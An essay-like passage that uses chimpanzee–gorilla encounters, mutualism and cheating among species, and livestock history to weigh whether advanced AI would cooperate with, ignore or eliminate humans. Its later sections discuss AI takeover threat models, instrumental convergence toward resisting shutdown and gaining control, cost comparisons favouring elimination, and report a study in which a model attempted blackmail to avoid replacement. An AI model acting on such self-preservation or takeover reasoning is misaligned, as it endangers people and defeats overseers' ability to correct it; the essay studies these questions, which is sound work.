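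The record of encounters between chimpanzees and gorillas in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, is much longer and more peaceful. *Interspecific interactions between sympatric apes* (Sanz, Strait and colleagues, 2022) combines it with reports from other sites. Berggorilla's summary of the same name gives 285 encounters at Goualougo, nearly all tolerant or friendly. Some involved threats and blows, but none was fatal, according to Mongabay's *study highlights friends with benefits relation between gorillas and chimps* (2022).

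| | Loango | Goualougo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2014–2019 | 1999–2020 |
| Recorded encounters | 11 | 285 |
| Encounters in which an ape died | 2 | 0 |
| Encounters with feeding in the same tree | 2 | About a third |

Many of the same males took part in both attacks at Loango, so the two killings are closer to one event than two. If every encounter had carried the same risk, the chance of a single event happening at Loango would be about 1 in 27, and the chance of two independent events both happening there would be about 1 in 800. Something about Loango probably mattered, but we can't tell from these odds whether it was the food, the place or those particular chimpanzees.

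Food can be plentiful even when its source is rare. Fig trees are extremely scarce at Goualougo, yet two-thirds of the shared meals included figs. According to ScienceAlert, a tree offers ripe figs for only three or four days. If it then holds more than one party can eat, an extra gorilla takes little from the chimpanzees. Berggorilla also mentions some evidence that the two species spend more time near each other when fruit is abundant. So the amount of food left for each animal may matter more than how much their diets overlap.

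Gorillas seem to gain more from the arrangement. Chimpanzees call loudly when they find ripe figs, and gorillas sometimes turn and walk towards the noise. The researchers never saw chimpanzees use gorillas to find food this way. Nobody is sure why the chimpanzees put up with it. Some of the contact is plainly social. Young apes sought out particular partners of the other species to play with, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Study reports first evidence of social relationships between chimpanzees, gorillas* describes ties between individuals that lasted for years.

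Elsewhere the two species mostly avoid each other. *A new southern limit for the distribution of African great apes*, a survey in Angola, recorded both at the same sites but never at the same time. *A multi-disciplinary comparison of great ape gut microbiota*, however, reports that local people in southeastern Cameroon told researchers about fights near fruiting trees and a gorilla killed by a chimpanzee. These accounts are hearsay, but they suggest that Loango may not be unique.

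Friendly contact between chimpanzees and gorillas can also spread disease, because the two species are similar enough to catch the same infections. At Goualougo, gorillas eat fruit that chimpanzees have dropped. Mixing between the species is one way a virus such as Ebola can spread. An Ebola outbreak in 2002 and 2003 killed around 5,000 gorillas, though it spread by many routes.

### Similarity, shared food and the cost of fighting

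Species with similar needs can benefit from each other, but they can also come into conflict. A gorilla can use a chimpanzee's call only because both want figs, and for the same reason they may fight when fruit runs short. Gorillas can then eat leaves and stems, which chimpanzees rely on much less. Neanderthals and modern humans were less able to avoid competing in this way, since both hunted large game in the same areas.

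Chimpanzees and gorillas also have a long history together. Their ancestors separated around eight million years ago, so the populations that couldn't coexist may already be gone. Washington University's account suggests that early hominins probably also met in tolerant settings. That is plausible for the several kinds of hominin that shared parts of South Africa two million years ago, but much less so for the last Neanderthals, who faced a species new to their region.

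Apes may also tolerate other ape species because fighting them is dangerous. Yntze van der Hoek of the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, who took no part in the Goualougo study, told Mongabay that aggression may be too risky for both species. A male gorilla can badly injure a chimpanzee, as happened in the first Loango attack. Outnumbering the gorillas made this risk more acceptable for the chimpanzees, much as hunting in groups lets smaller carnivores kill larger ones. If two species are at peace only because fighting is too risky, a change in numbers or weapons can end that peace.

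Human hunters gained that advantage over every large land animal, and what happened to those animals then depended on what people wanted. Nearly half of living mammal species that weigh at least 10 kilograms are now threatened with extinction. Yet Europe's wolf population has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1960s, even though wolves are no better able to resist people with guns than they were then. Svenning and colleagues attribute the growth to greater tolerance among people.

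## When do different species cooperate, and what limits cheating?

Europe's wolves recovered because people tolerated them, but many species go further and help one another, often giving up something to do so. This is hard to explain, because natural selection doesn't favour a trait merely for helping another species. A plant that makes extra nectar may feed many bees, but the trait spreads only if it helps the plant leave more seeds. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that a structure that existed only for the good of another species would annihilate his theory.

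Helpful partners can also be exploited, as beans, peas and other legumes show. Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules, small swellings on the plant's roots, where they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen, as this process is called, takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply, and a single plant usually houses several strains. Suppose a plant has ten strains, and a strain that fixes nitrogen uses 1 unit of energy and makes the plant healthy enough to give back 3 units, split evenly among all ten. That strain gets back 0.3 units, so it loses 0.7 overall. A strain that fixes nothing gets the same 0.3 without using any energy. Cheats should therefore take over, even though every strain would gain 2 units if they all fixed nitrogen.

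*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* notes that mutualisms are abundant and widespread even though selection pushes each partner to invest as little as it can.

### Why kinship gives no direct support

Within a species, kin selection explains much costly help. The biologist William Hamilton worked out when it does so in 1964. Let c be the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and let r be their relatedness, the probability that they share a gene through common descent. Selection favours helping if

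r × b > c

Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If helping lowers the helper's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the relative's by 3, natural selection favors helping a full sibling, because half of 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1. It doesn't favor helping a first cousin, because an eighth of 3 is 0.375, which is less than 1.

Relatedness, r, is effectively zero between members of different species, even though humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA. Selection changes the proportions of competing variants within a population, and a chimpanzee's baby adds no copy of any variant to the human population. Because the benefit to the chimpanzee is multiplied by r, even a large benefit can't make up for any offspring a human loses by helping.

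Kinship could still matter indirectly, if the partner passed the benefit on to the helper's relatives. Rhizobia, for example, might gain from feeding a plant that then leaked food to related bacteria in the nearby soil. *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (West, Kiers and colleagues, 2002) presents models that count against this explanation, and against the idea that rhizobia fix nitrogen simply because a bigger plant has more to give them. The second idea is weak because cheats share in the bigger plant too, as in the ten-strain example.

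### Help as a by-product

Help needs no special explanation if the helper would have done the same thing anyway. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* contrasts this by-product help with help in which both partners invest now for a later return. Partners are tempted to cheat only when helping is an investment.

In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves hunt rodents among herds of grazing monkeys called geladas. *Solitary Ethiopian wolves increase predation success on rodents* (Venkataraman, Kerby and colleagues, 2015) reports that, over two months in 2011, wolves succeeded in 16 of 24 attempts among geladas but in only 15 of 61 away from them. The monkeys may flush rodents out of the grass as they graze, or their noise and movement may make it harder for rodents to notice the wolf, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2015). The study was observational, so part of the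 difference could arise because herds graze where rodents are easy to catch.

The wolves rarely attack young geladas, even though one would be a bigger meal than a rodent. African Wildlife Foundation's *Monkeys and Wolves Make a Last Stand Together* mentions a single failed attempt in eight years of research. Geladas tolerate quiet wolves, but they run long distances to the cliffs when they meet aggressive dogs, and they would presumably also run from a wolf that killed infants.

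Only the wolves clearly benefit from this arrangement. They leave gelada infants alone because an undisturbed herd helps them more than one meal would. They would lose that reason if the rodents disappeared, or if they learned to hunt equally well without the geladas.

### Repeated exchange and unequal strength

When help is costly, a partner may take it and give nothing back. Repetition can make this unprofitable. Let w be the chance, after each round, that the same two parties meet again. Suppose each plays tit for tat, which means helping at the first meeting and then copying whatever the other did last time. Two such players meet 1/(1 − w) times on average and gain b − c each time, so each can expect (b − c)/(1 − w). A cheat who meets a tit-for-tat player gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation pays better than cheating if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which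 simplifies to

w > c/b

With c = 1 and b = 3, cooperation earns more than cheating only if the chance of another round is above one third. If the chance is one half, the players can expect two rounds, and cooperation earns 4 units against 3 for cheating. If it is one quarter, cooperation earns only 2.67 units, less than the 3 from cheating.

Each side has to meet this condition with its own cost and its own return. The table applies it to the stronger side as the value of what it receives changes:

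| Cost to the stronger side | Value of the help it receives | Chance of another round it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Above 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.25 | Above 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | None is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Above 0.2 |

If the weaker side can return only 0.5, w would have to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability. The stronger side loses half a unit at every meeting, so meeting more often adds to its losses. But greater strength doesn't always end an exchange, because a stronger party may also lose less by helping. If helping takes only 0.1 from it, a return of 0.5 is enough.

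The model leaves out force, since the worst either side can do in it is stop helping. Giving up 1 to receive 3 leaves a gain of 2 per round. A party that could seize the same benefit while giving up only 0.5 would gain 2.5, and it would have no reason to trade however often the two met. So a much stronger successor would have reason to trade with humans only if they had something it wanted and trading left it better off than taking the thing or making its own.

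### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

Humans are the stronger side in their partnership with the greater honeyguide, an African bird, which is one of the few they have with free-living wild animals. The bird can find bees' nests, and people have the fire and tools to subdue the bees and open the nests. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes how a honey hunter calls, and a honeyguide approaches, chatters and flies towards a nest. After the hunter takes the honey, the bird eats the wax left behind.

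Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether honeyguides respond to the special sound that honey-hunters in Mozambique make, comparing it with other human and animal sounds of similar loudness. The special sound raised the chance of being guided by a honeyguide from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the overall chance of being guided to a bees' nest from 17 to 54 per cent. Those figures imply that about four-fifths of guided searches ended at a nest, compared with about half after the other sounds, so the special sound seems to make guiding more successful as well as more likely.

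The hunters lose little by giving honeyguides wax, because they mainly want the honey. *To Bees or Not to Bees* reports that Yao hunters in northern Mozambique consistently give the birds wax after a harvest. They believe that an unrewarded honeyguide will guide less often in future or lead them to dangerous animals. Honeyguides sometimes lead people to other animals, but the study concludes that this is probably not punishment. The hunters' belief may keep them giving wax even if the birds never retaliate.

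In Eswatini, the partnership no longer supports many livelihoods. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers for *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*. Hunting with the birds is still common there, but mostly as recreation for young boys who herd cattle, so it could end if the boys found something they liked better. The birds would lose some wax, but they also eat insects, so they would lose less than an animal that depended entirely on people.

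### How partners limit cheating

Cleaner wrasse, small fish on coral reefs, eat parasites off larger fish, which biologists call clients. The cleaners prefer the client's mucus, but eating it counts as cheating. A client jolts when a cleaner bites it, so observers can count the bites.

According to *Helping in humans and other animals*, experiments on these fish show that clients control cleaners in several ways, including punishment and choice of partner. A client that can reach several cleaners can leave one that cheats and visit another, while a client with only one cleaner nearby can punish it by chasing it. A cleaner's reputation matters too, because clients that see it cheat may stay away.

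*The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* found that well-fed cleaners cheated their clients less, both on the reef and in three experiments with live clients. We would expect them to cheat more if they cooperated only because they needed their clients. The researchers also offered cleaners two foods on Plexiglas plates, one standing in for parasites and the other for mucus. Well-fed cleaners again ate more of the food they liked less when the temptation was low, but they cheated when it was high.

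Punishment between unequal partners tends to restrain the weaker one. Cleaner fish sometimes serve a client in pairs, and if the female bites the client, it may leave and cost the male his meal. The larger male may then attack her. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012), in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*, found that males were more aggressive towards unfamiliar females than towards their usual partners. Females, in turn, ate more of the food they liked less when paired with unfamiliar males. The threat of punishment made the females more cooperative, but a female has little power to punish a larger male in return.

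A partner can punish without violence if it controls something that the other needs. Members of the team that had modelled rhizobia tested this in soybeans in a study published in 2003. They replaced the air around some roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen, which cut nitrogen fixation to an estimated 1 per cent of normal. They compared these bacteria with bacteria of the same strain in ordinary air, so inherited differences between strains could not explain the results. They ran the test on whole plants, on plants with roots divided between the two gases, and on pairs of single nodules.

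The bacteria that fixed almost no nitrogen had about 50 per cent lower reproductive success than those that fixed it normally. They had saved energy, so they should have multiplied faster if the plants had treated all nodules alike. Within two days, their nodules also contained less oxygen, which suggests that the plants limited the bacteria by restricting their oxygen supply. Lack of nitrogen probably wasn't the cause, because the researchers calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have given the bacteria enough nitrogen to quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules.

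Biologists call this a sanction, though the plant need only respond to a shortage of nitrogen. In the ten-strain example, a strain saves 0.7 units by supplying no nitrogen, so a sanction that takes away more than 0.7 units removes the advantage of cheating.

Studies of other legumes differ on when plants exert this control. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) found signs that plants recognise good partners early, but no evidence that they later reward them with larger nodules. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* found that pea plants could not distinguish a working strain from an otherwise identical idle one before the nodules formed. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) used both mutant bacteria and argon to study a relative of alfalfa, and linked the plant's sanctions to its defences against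 harmful microbes.

Sanctions may also miss small-scale cheating. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* points out that earlier tests used strains that differed widely in how much nitrogen they fixed, in some cases by around 50 per cent. If plants respond only to large shortfalls, a strain that fixes slightly less than its share could escape sanctions. Cheats may also be partly protected when they share a nodule with bacteria that fix nitrogen. Strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils, so sanctions have not eliminated cheating.

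### Partners that reproduce together

Partners gain much less by cheating when neither can reproduce without the other. Some bacteria live inside insects and pass from a mother to her eggs. They leave descendants only if she does, so a strain that weakens her usually harms itself. In the ten-strain example, a strain that had the plant to itself would give up 1 unit and get back all 3.

Rhizobia lack this tie because each new plant picks up its bacteria from the soil. Mitochondria have an extreme form of the tie, since they descend from free-living bacteria that became permanent parts of larger cells. Even partners with a shared line of descent can have conflicting interests over how much of their common resources each receives, or which offspring get them.

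### Do mutualisms usually break down?

If selection always rewards cheating, mutualisms should be fragile. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) identifies three ways they can end: a partner becomes harmful, switches to a new partner, or lives without one. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* cites invading ants that disrupted the partnership between African acacia trees and their resident ants. It also cites breakdowns through evolutionary change in corals and pollinating wasps.

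A partner may withdraw because it can get the same benefit elsewhere with less effort. Plants trade sugar for nutrients with fungi on their roots, and corals have a similar exchange with the algae inside them. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) combined the results of many studies in which these systems received extra nutrients. Almost everywhere, the plants or algae benefited at the expense of their partners. What the fungi and corals offered had become less valuable, though they were no worse as partners than before.

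Stress can also end a mutualism. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that relied on each other for amino acids. Under stresses that threatened both partners, bacteria survived by evolving to do without the exchange.

Other evidence suggests that mutualisms are more stable than the theory of cheating implies. *Scent of a Symbiont* cites a combined analysis of studies of legumes and rhizobia, which found that what is good for one partner is usually good for the other. Many mutations that harm the plant also make the bacteria less competitive, and mutations that help the bacteria at the plant's expense are rare. The partners' interests still diverge at some point. In a model of their metabolism, larger nodules at first helped the plant grow, but beyond a certain size they reduced its growth.

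Evolutionary trees also suggest that shifts from mutualism to parasitism are rare. Across all seed plants, biologists have identified only about 25 separate times that a lineage completely lost its partnership with the most common kind of root fungus. These losses lasted only where the plants had other root partners or other ways to get nutrients. The count may miss lineages that lost their fungi, found no substitute and died out, because they would be hard to detect. But it suggests that long partnerships end more often because a replacement arrives than because a partner cheats.

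### What livestock gain and lose

People and cattle are mutualists by the biologist's definition. People get meat, milk, leather and labour, and cattle now number around 1.5 billion. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

But cattle have almost no control over their lives. Farmers decide which cattle mate and often use artificial insemination. They usually take dairy calves from their mothers within days, and they slaughter most beef cattle within about three years, although a cow can live for twenty. Cattle can have high fitness despite a high death rate if farmers breed enough replacements.

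Cattle also can't use the controls that limit cheating in other mutualisms. A client fish can leave a bad cleaner, and a soybean can restrict oxygen to a nodule that isn't fixing nitrogen. A cow can't look for a better farmer, and if she gives less milk, the farmer may send her to slaughter. Breeders have also favoured animals that are easy to handle, and people can do the same with AI systems as long as they control which ones are copied. Cattle do benefit from the farmer's interest in their health, but only as far as their health serves what the farmer wants.

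Even the gain in numbers can disappear when people find a substitute. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over most of their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million remained. Owners had sent many to slaughter and bred far fewer to replace them.

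## Can past encounters between species give odds for humans and AI?

Someone who compares humans with bees, which farmers still need, will be more hopeful than someone who compares humans with horses. It might seem fairer to count every known relation between species and see how most turned out.

### The argument that most encounters end peacefully

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes the strongest argument of this kind in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that powerful agents with different goals overwhelmingly end up benefiting, avoiding or ignoring each other. He sees no reason to expect a different pattern between humans and a powerful misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

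He illustrates each outcome with an organism. Bees in 10,000 BC might have feared that humans would one day reshape the world. They would have been right about human power but would have overestimated the danger, because people turned out to need pollination. An AI might likewise protect people because they are useful or might be later. Jellyfish are his example of avoidance. They sting people and people sometimes kill them, but it is easier for people to swim somewhere else than to exterminate them. Plankton, his example of indifference, are the model he finds most plausible for AI. An AI devoted to making art or mastering Go might think about people as rarely as people think about plankton.

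An AI would be far more capable than humans, but Brennan-Marquez thinks this would make avoidance and cooperation easier, as well as destruction. For example, if people could kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy, but the same technology let a diver kill only the jellyfish in her way, nobody would need to kill the rest. Destruction also tends to get harder as it goes on, because the victims adapt and fight back. So an AI that needed electricity might find a better source, or share the existing one, rather than seize it all.

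In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that natural selection is very likely to produce mutualism and cooperation between species. They also deny that intelligence decides which species survive. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of new kinds of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

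They write that when one species does eliminate another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that AI now does none of these, because people supply its energy and chips, it can't hunt, and people control its effect on the climate. Because AI can't maintain itself without people, they expect a superintelligent AI to preserve them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

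Richards and colleagues also say their argument would fail if machines ran everything from mines and shipping to power plants and chip factories, because an AI might then decide it no longer needed people. They think such an economy is a long way off and expect people to have many chances to intervene before then. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect safety while AI depends on people, but it doesn't provide odds for what happens afterwards.

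### Most pairs of species never meet

The nearly two million known species form about two trillion possible pairs, and in most of them neither species has noticeably affected the other. Counting these pairs as peaceful makes peace look almost universal. Brennan-Marquez relies partly on such cases when he points out that humans avoid or ignore far more ocean species than all the mammal species they have met. That comparison reflects how many species live in the sea more than how people treat the species they meet.

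An AI built by people, trained on their writing and powered by their electricity would not be a stranger in this sense, so the relevant cases are those in which two species had substantial contact. Those cases account for a much larger share of the harmful outcomes.

### The relations we can observe are those that lasted

Even among species that do interact, we mostly see those that survived. Suppose 100 pairs of species meet for the first time. In 40 pairs the species do each other no harm. In the other 60 they compete fiercely, and in 45 of those one species dies out. A later observer finds the 55 pairs in which both species survived, 40 of them harmless, and concludes that 73 per cent of encounters are harmless, when the correct figure is 40 per cent.

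Bunin (2016), in *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities*, showed that this happens in a more realistic model. He extended the Lotka–Volterra equations to many species and drew the overlaps between them at random, sometimes including negative ones, which mean one species helps another. He then worked out which species would persist. In simulations that started with 15 species, sometimes only six or seven remained. On average, the survivors competed less with one another, or helped one another more, than the original species had.

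In Bunin's model, the community ended up with less conflict because the losing species died out, not because any species evolved to be more cooperative. Some of the cooperation that Richards and colleagues see in nature could have arisen this way, so it doesn't by itself show that species meeting for the first time will come to cooperate.

Ecologists can observe introduced species soon after they arrive, which provides a partial check on how peaceful first encounters are. The low number of extinctions among native island plants suggests that some first encounters really are peaceful. But a survey of living species would miss the island animals that introduced predators wiped out.

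### Indifference can be deadly

Brennan-Marquez counts indifference among the non-catastrophic outcomes, but an indifferent party can still do great harm. If a farmer clears a forest and its beetles die out, that should count as a catastrophe even if the farmer never thought about them.

He accepts that people's indifference has harmed many rainforest species, but argues that the outcome depends on what the AI wants. If it wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere for a physics experiment, humanity might be doomed, but an AI that wanted only to play Go might leave people alone. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use the number of species people ignore to judge how dangerous an indifferent AI would be. We would need to know what it wanted and how much land, energy and material it would use to get it, since even an AI that wanted only to play Go might want more computers to play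 it better.

*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post written partly in response to comparisons between humans and ants, argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. The history of life doesn't support so strong a claim, since humans have ignored most species without eliminating them. But indifference can still do great damage, as the Devonian plants show. They had no intentions, and their growth may have helped to eliminate most species.

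### Greater capability need not lower every cost equally

Brennan-Marquez is right that capability alone doesn't determine the outcome. But if destruction and coexistence both come to require fewer resources, the balance between them may still change. Suppose a stronger party would need 100 units of resources to eliminate a weaker one, or 2 units a year to live alongside it. If it plans 40 years ahead, coexistence takes 80 units, which is less than elimination. The table shows how greater capability could affect this choice.

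| Change in costs | Cost of elimination | Cost of 40 years of coexistence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | Coexistence |
| Both fall by half | 50 | 40 | Coexistence |
| Elimination falls by 90%, coexistence by half | 10 | 40 | Elimination |
| Elimination falls by half, coexistence by 90% | 50 | 8 | Coexistence |

The choice also depends on how far ahead a party plans. With the original figures, a party that planned 100 years ahead would expect to lose 200 units by coexisting, so it would choose elimination. An AI that expected to run indefinitely might plan much further ahead.

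More capable agents can also give up more by coexisting with others. People who can't drain a marsh lose little by leaving it to its birds, but people with pumps give up the wheat they could grow there every year. An AI that could do more with land and energy would give up more by leaving them to humans.

Humans could also threaten an AI by building a rival AI, a kind of threat that jellyfish can't pose to humans. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues in a note that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. Brennan-Marquez replies to arguments of this type that even weak groups can do their enemies great harm, which makes attacking them dangerous. That protects people only while they can still seriously harm the AI, and the same ability gives the AI a reason to remove them.

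Human history is one test of what happens when a species becomes much more capable, and the results are mixed. Modern extinction rates are roughly 100 to 1,000 times the natural background rate, so greater human capability has clearly harmed many other species. But the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* describes a study by the biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens that found signs of recent improvement. Conservation may explain part of the improvement, but many of the most vulnerable island species had already died out.

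### The choice of cases decides the odds

Depending on which past cases we choose as the reference class, the extinction risk for humans could appear negligible or almost certain.

| Cases counted | Share that died out |
|---|---|
| All known species since 1500 | About 0.05% |
| Species that experts have formally assessed | About 0.6% |
| Species of large animals after humans arrived | About 50% |
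| Plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, over roughly 50,000 years | 81% |
| Three other kinds of human alive when modern humans spread beyond Africa | 100% |

The first figure comes from dividing the 912 extinctions that Saban and Wiens examined by nearly two million known species. But Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) reports that experts have formally assessed only about 7.5 per cent of known plants and animals. Dividing by the number assessed gives the estimate in the second row, which is about 13 times higher. Neither figure is quite right, because some unassessed species have probably died out unnoticed and experts have not chosen at random which species to assess.

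The last row refers to Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia. All three are extinct, but nobody knows how many of them modern humans eliminated. The figure is 33 per cent if humans caused only the Neanderthals' extinction, and zero if climate or bad luck caused all three.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made the most thorough attempt to turn such cases into odds. He looked for events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and gave the most weight to the arrival of unusually intelligent or capable species. For large animals, he started from the 50 per cent loss after humans arrived. He reasoned that humans might be a poor sample of intelligent species, since other great apes had caused no extinctions that he knew of. Averaging the loss over all eight great ape species gave 6.25 per cent, and averaging over about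 450 primate species gave 0.11 per cent.

All three calculations use the same evidence about large animals. Their answers differ by a factor of 450 because Freitas-Groff changed which species counted as comparable to AI. The estimate for extinctions within a period equivalent to fifty years also depended on his method of averaging. It was 6.7 per cent with an ordinary weighted average and 0.5 per cent with a geometric average, which very small values pull down more.

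Across all of Freitas-Groff's reference classes, which also included inventions and natural disasters, his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He offers them as starting points to adjust. Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This helps explain a disagreement, but it doesn't establish which comparison is right.

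The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject animal extinctions as a reference class for AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that past cases are a good guide to a new one only when a similar process produces it. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, and choosing a different group might change the estimate by perhaps 20 per cent. They write that animal extinctions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's estimates concern what happens once such an AI exists, so the objection about building it doesn't affect them, but the objection about losing control does.

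*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities partly because they let people check who predicts well. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this wouldn't work for very unlikely disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same except for never going below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better.

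### Why a few related cases can't settle the odds

If we start by treating every level of risk as equally likely, then after *n* encounters, in *k* of which one species eliminates the other, the estimated risk for the next encounter is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The estimate is 4/5, or 80 per cent, if modern humans eliminated all three of the other kinds of human, and 1/5, or 20 per cent, if they eliminated none. It therefore depends heavily on why the other humans died out, which is still disputed. Even the 20 per cent reflects the starting assumption, since it is the estimate when no eliminations have been observed.

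The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent. If each carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, three independent encounters would all end in extinction only once in 1,000 times, so three extinctions would be strong evidence that the risk was higher. But if one advantage of modern humans, such as better weapons, determined all three results, the chance would be one in ten. The extinctions of many large mammals are not independent either, because the same species hunted them all.

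The causes of extinction change even within the same kind of encounter. Nearly two-thirds of the 912 extinct species lived on islands, and introduced species caused many of the losses, but the main threat now is habitat destruction. Wiens therefore warns against using past extinctions to predict future ones, even for plants and animals.

### What a useful comparison would need to share

Brennan-Marquez accepts that AI may have different needs from animals and may develop in a different environment. He responds by separating the essential features of past relations between species from the accidental ones. His argument therefore rests on mechanisms rather than on a count of past encounters.

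The four features that matter most are how much the two sides need the same resources, whether the weaker side can resist, whether the stronger side depends on the weaker, and whether the two can make and keep agreements.

| Weaker side | Shares scarce resources | Can resist | Stronger side needs it | Can bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees facing farmers | Some land | A little | Yes | No |
| Jellyfish facing swimmers | Hardly any | A little | No | No |
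| Plankton facing humans | Hardly any | No | Yes, for oxygen and fish | No |
| Large mammals facing hunters | Land and food | Some | For meat, with substitutes | No |
| Neanderthals facing modern humans | Game and shelter | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Humans facing advanced AI | Energy, land and materials | At first | At first | Yes, if both can enforce a deal |

Freitas-Groff considers whether animal extinctions are irrelevant to AI because they were caused by disease, predation and over-hunting. He treats all three as ways a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard to its neighbours, which an AI could also do. This makes overlap in resources more important than exactly how past species died, so jellyfish and plankton are poor comparisons for humans, because people want very little of what those species use.

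Like bees, humans are useful to the stronger side, but an AI could stop needing them, as people stopped needing horses. Humans also use the same important resources as the newcomer, as Neanderthals did, but they can shape AI before it becomes powerful. Unlike bees, people can explain what they want and offer something in return, though they can also break agreements and plan against an AI.

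## Does intelligence bring kindness towards other species?

An AI that no longer needed people would have little reason to bargain with them, so their future would depend on its motives. Some people fear that a more intelligent agent would want to dominate humans, while others hope that it would be wise enough to treat them well. Both views assume that intelligence comes with a particular motive.

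### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador reject the first view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay. They argue that intelligence helps an agent achieve goals but doesn't supply them. In their view, people associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent, but they live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males fight over mates, though nobody considers them more intelligent than the females. AI systems never had to compete for mates or survival, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to want to take over.

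But an agent can seek power without any drive to dominate. Suppose engineers ask an AI to keep a hospital's electricity on. The AI will fail if someone shuts it down, and is more likely to succeed with spare fuel and control over the grid. Most other goals also give an agent reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects smart AI agents to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*).

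These reasons are weak for a system with a ten-minute task, which would gain little from controlling a power station. They are strongest for an agent that has long-term goals, can gain power easily and gives no weight to what happens to the people in its way.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to real intelligence. An agent that judged everything by a single goal would have to consider endless obstacles, from rust to nesting birds, and every possible way of removing them, which no computer could do. Intelligent agents succeed by ignoring most possibilities, and language models do so by following patterns in human writing. Heylighen therefore expects that a language model asked to make as many paperclips as possible would never consider using human bodies as raw material.

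Heylighen's argument shows that no agent could remove every obstacle, but an agent might still remove the obvious ones. He estimates that a chess game has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, far too many to examine, yet chess programs still beat every human player. They capture pieces and restrict their opponents' moves because this usually helps them win.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether language models would act on such reasons. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, and it may have been imitating stories about blackmail rather than working out a plan. Either way, it tried to preserve itself without having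 evolved a survival instinct.

### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that reasoning leads to moral concern. He accepts that altruism began with help for relatives and for those who could return it. But people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" won't persuade anyone else. They need reasons others could accept, which means treating their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. Singer argues that once they accept this, they have no good reason to limit their concern to their own tribe, or even their own species. He compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go.

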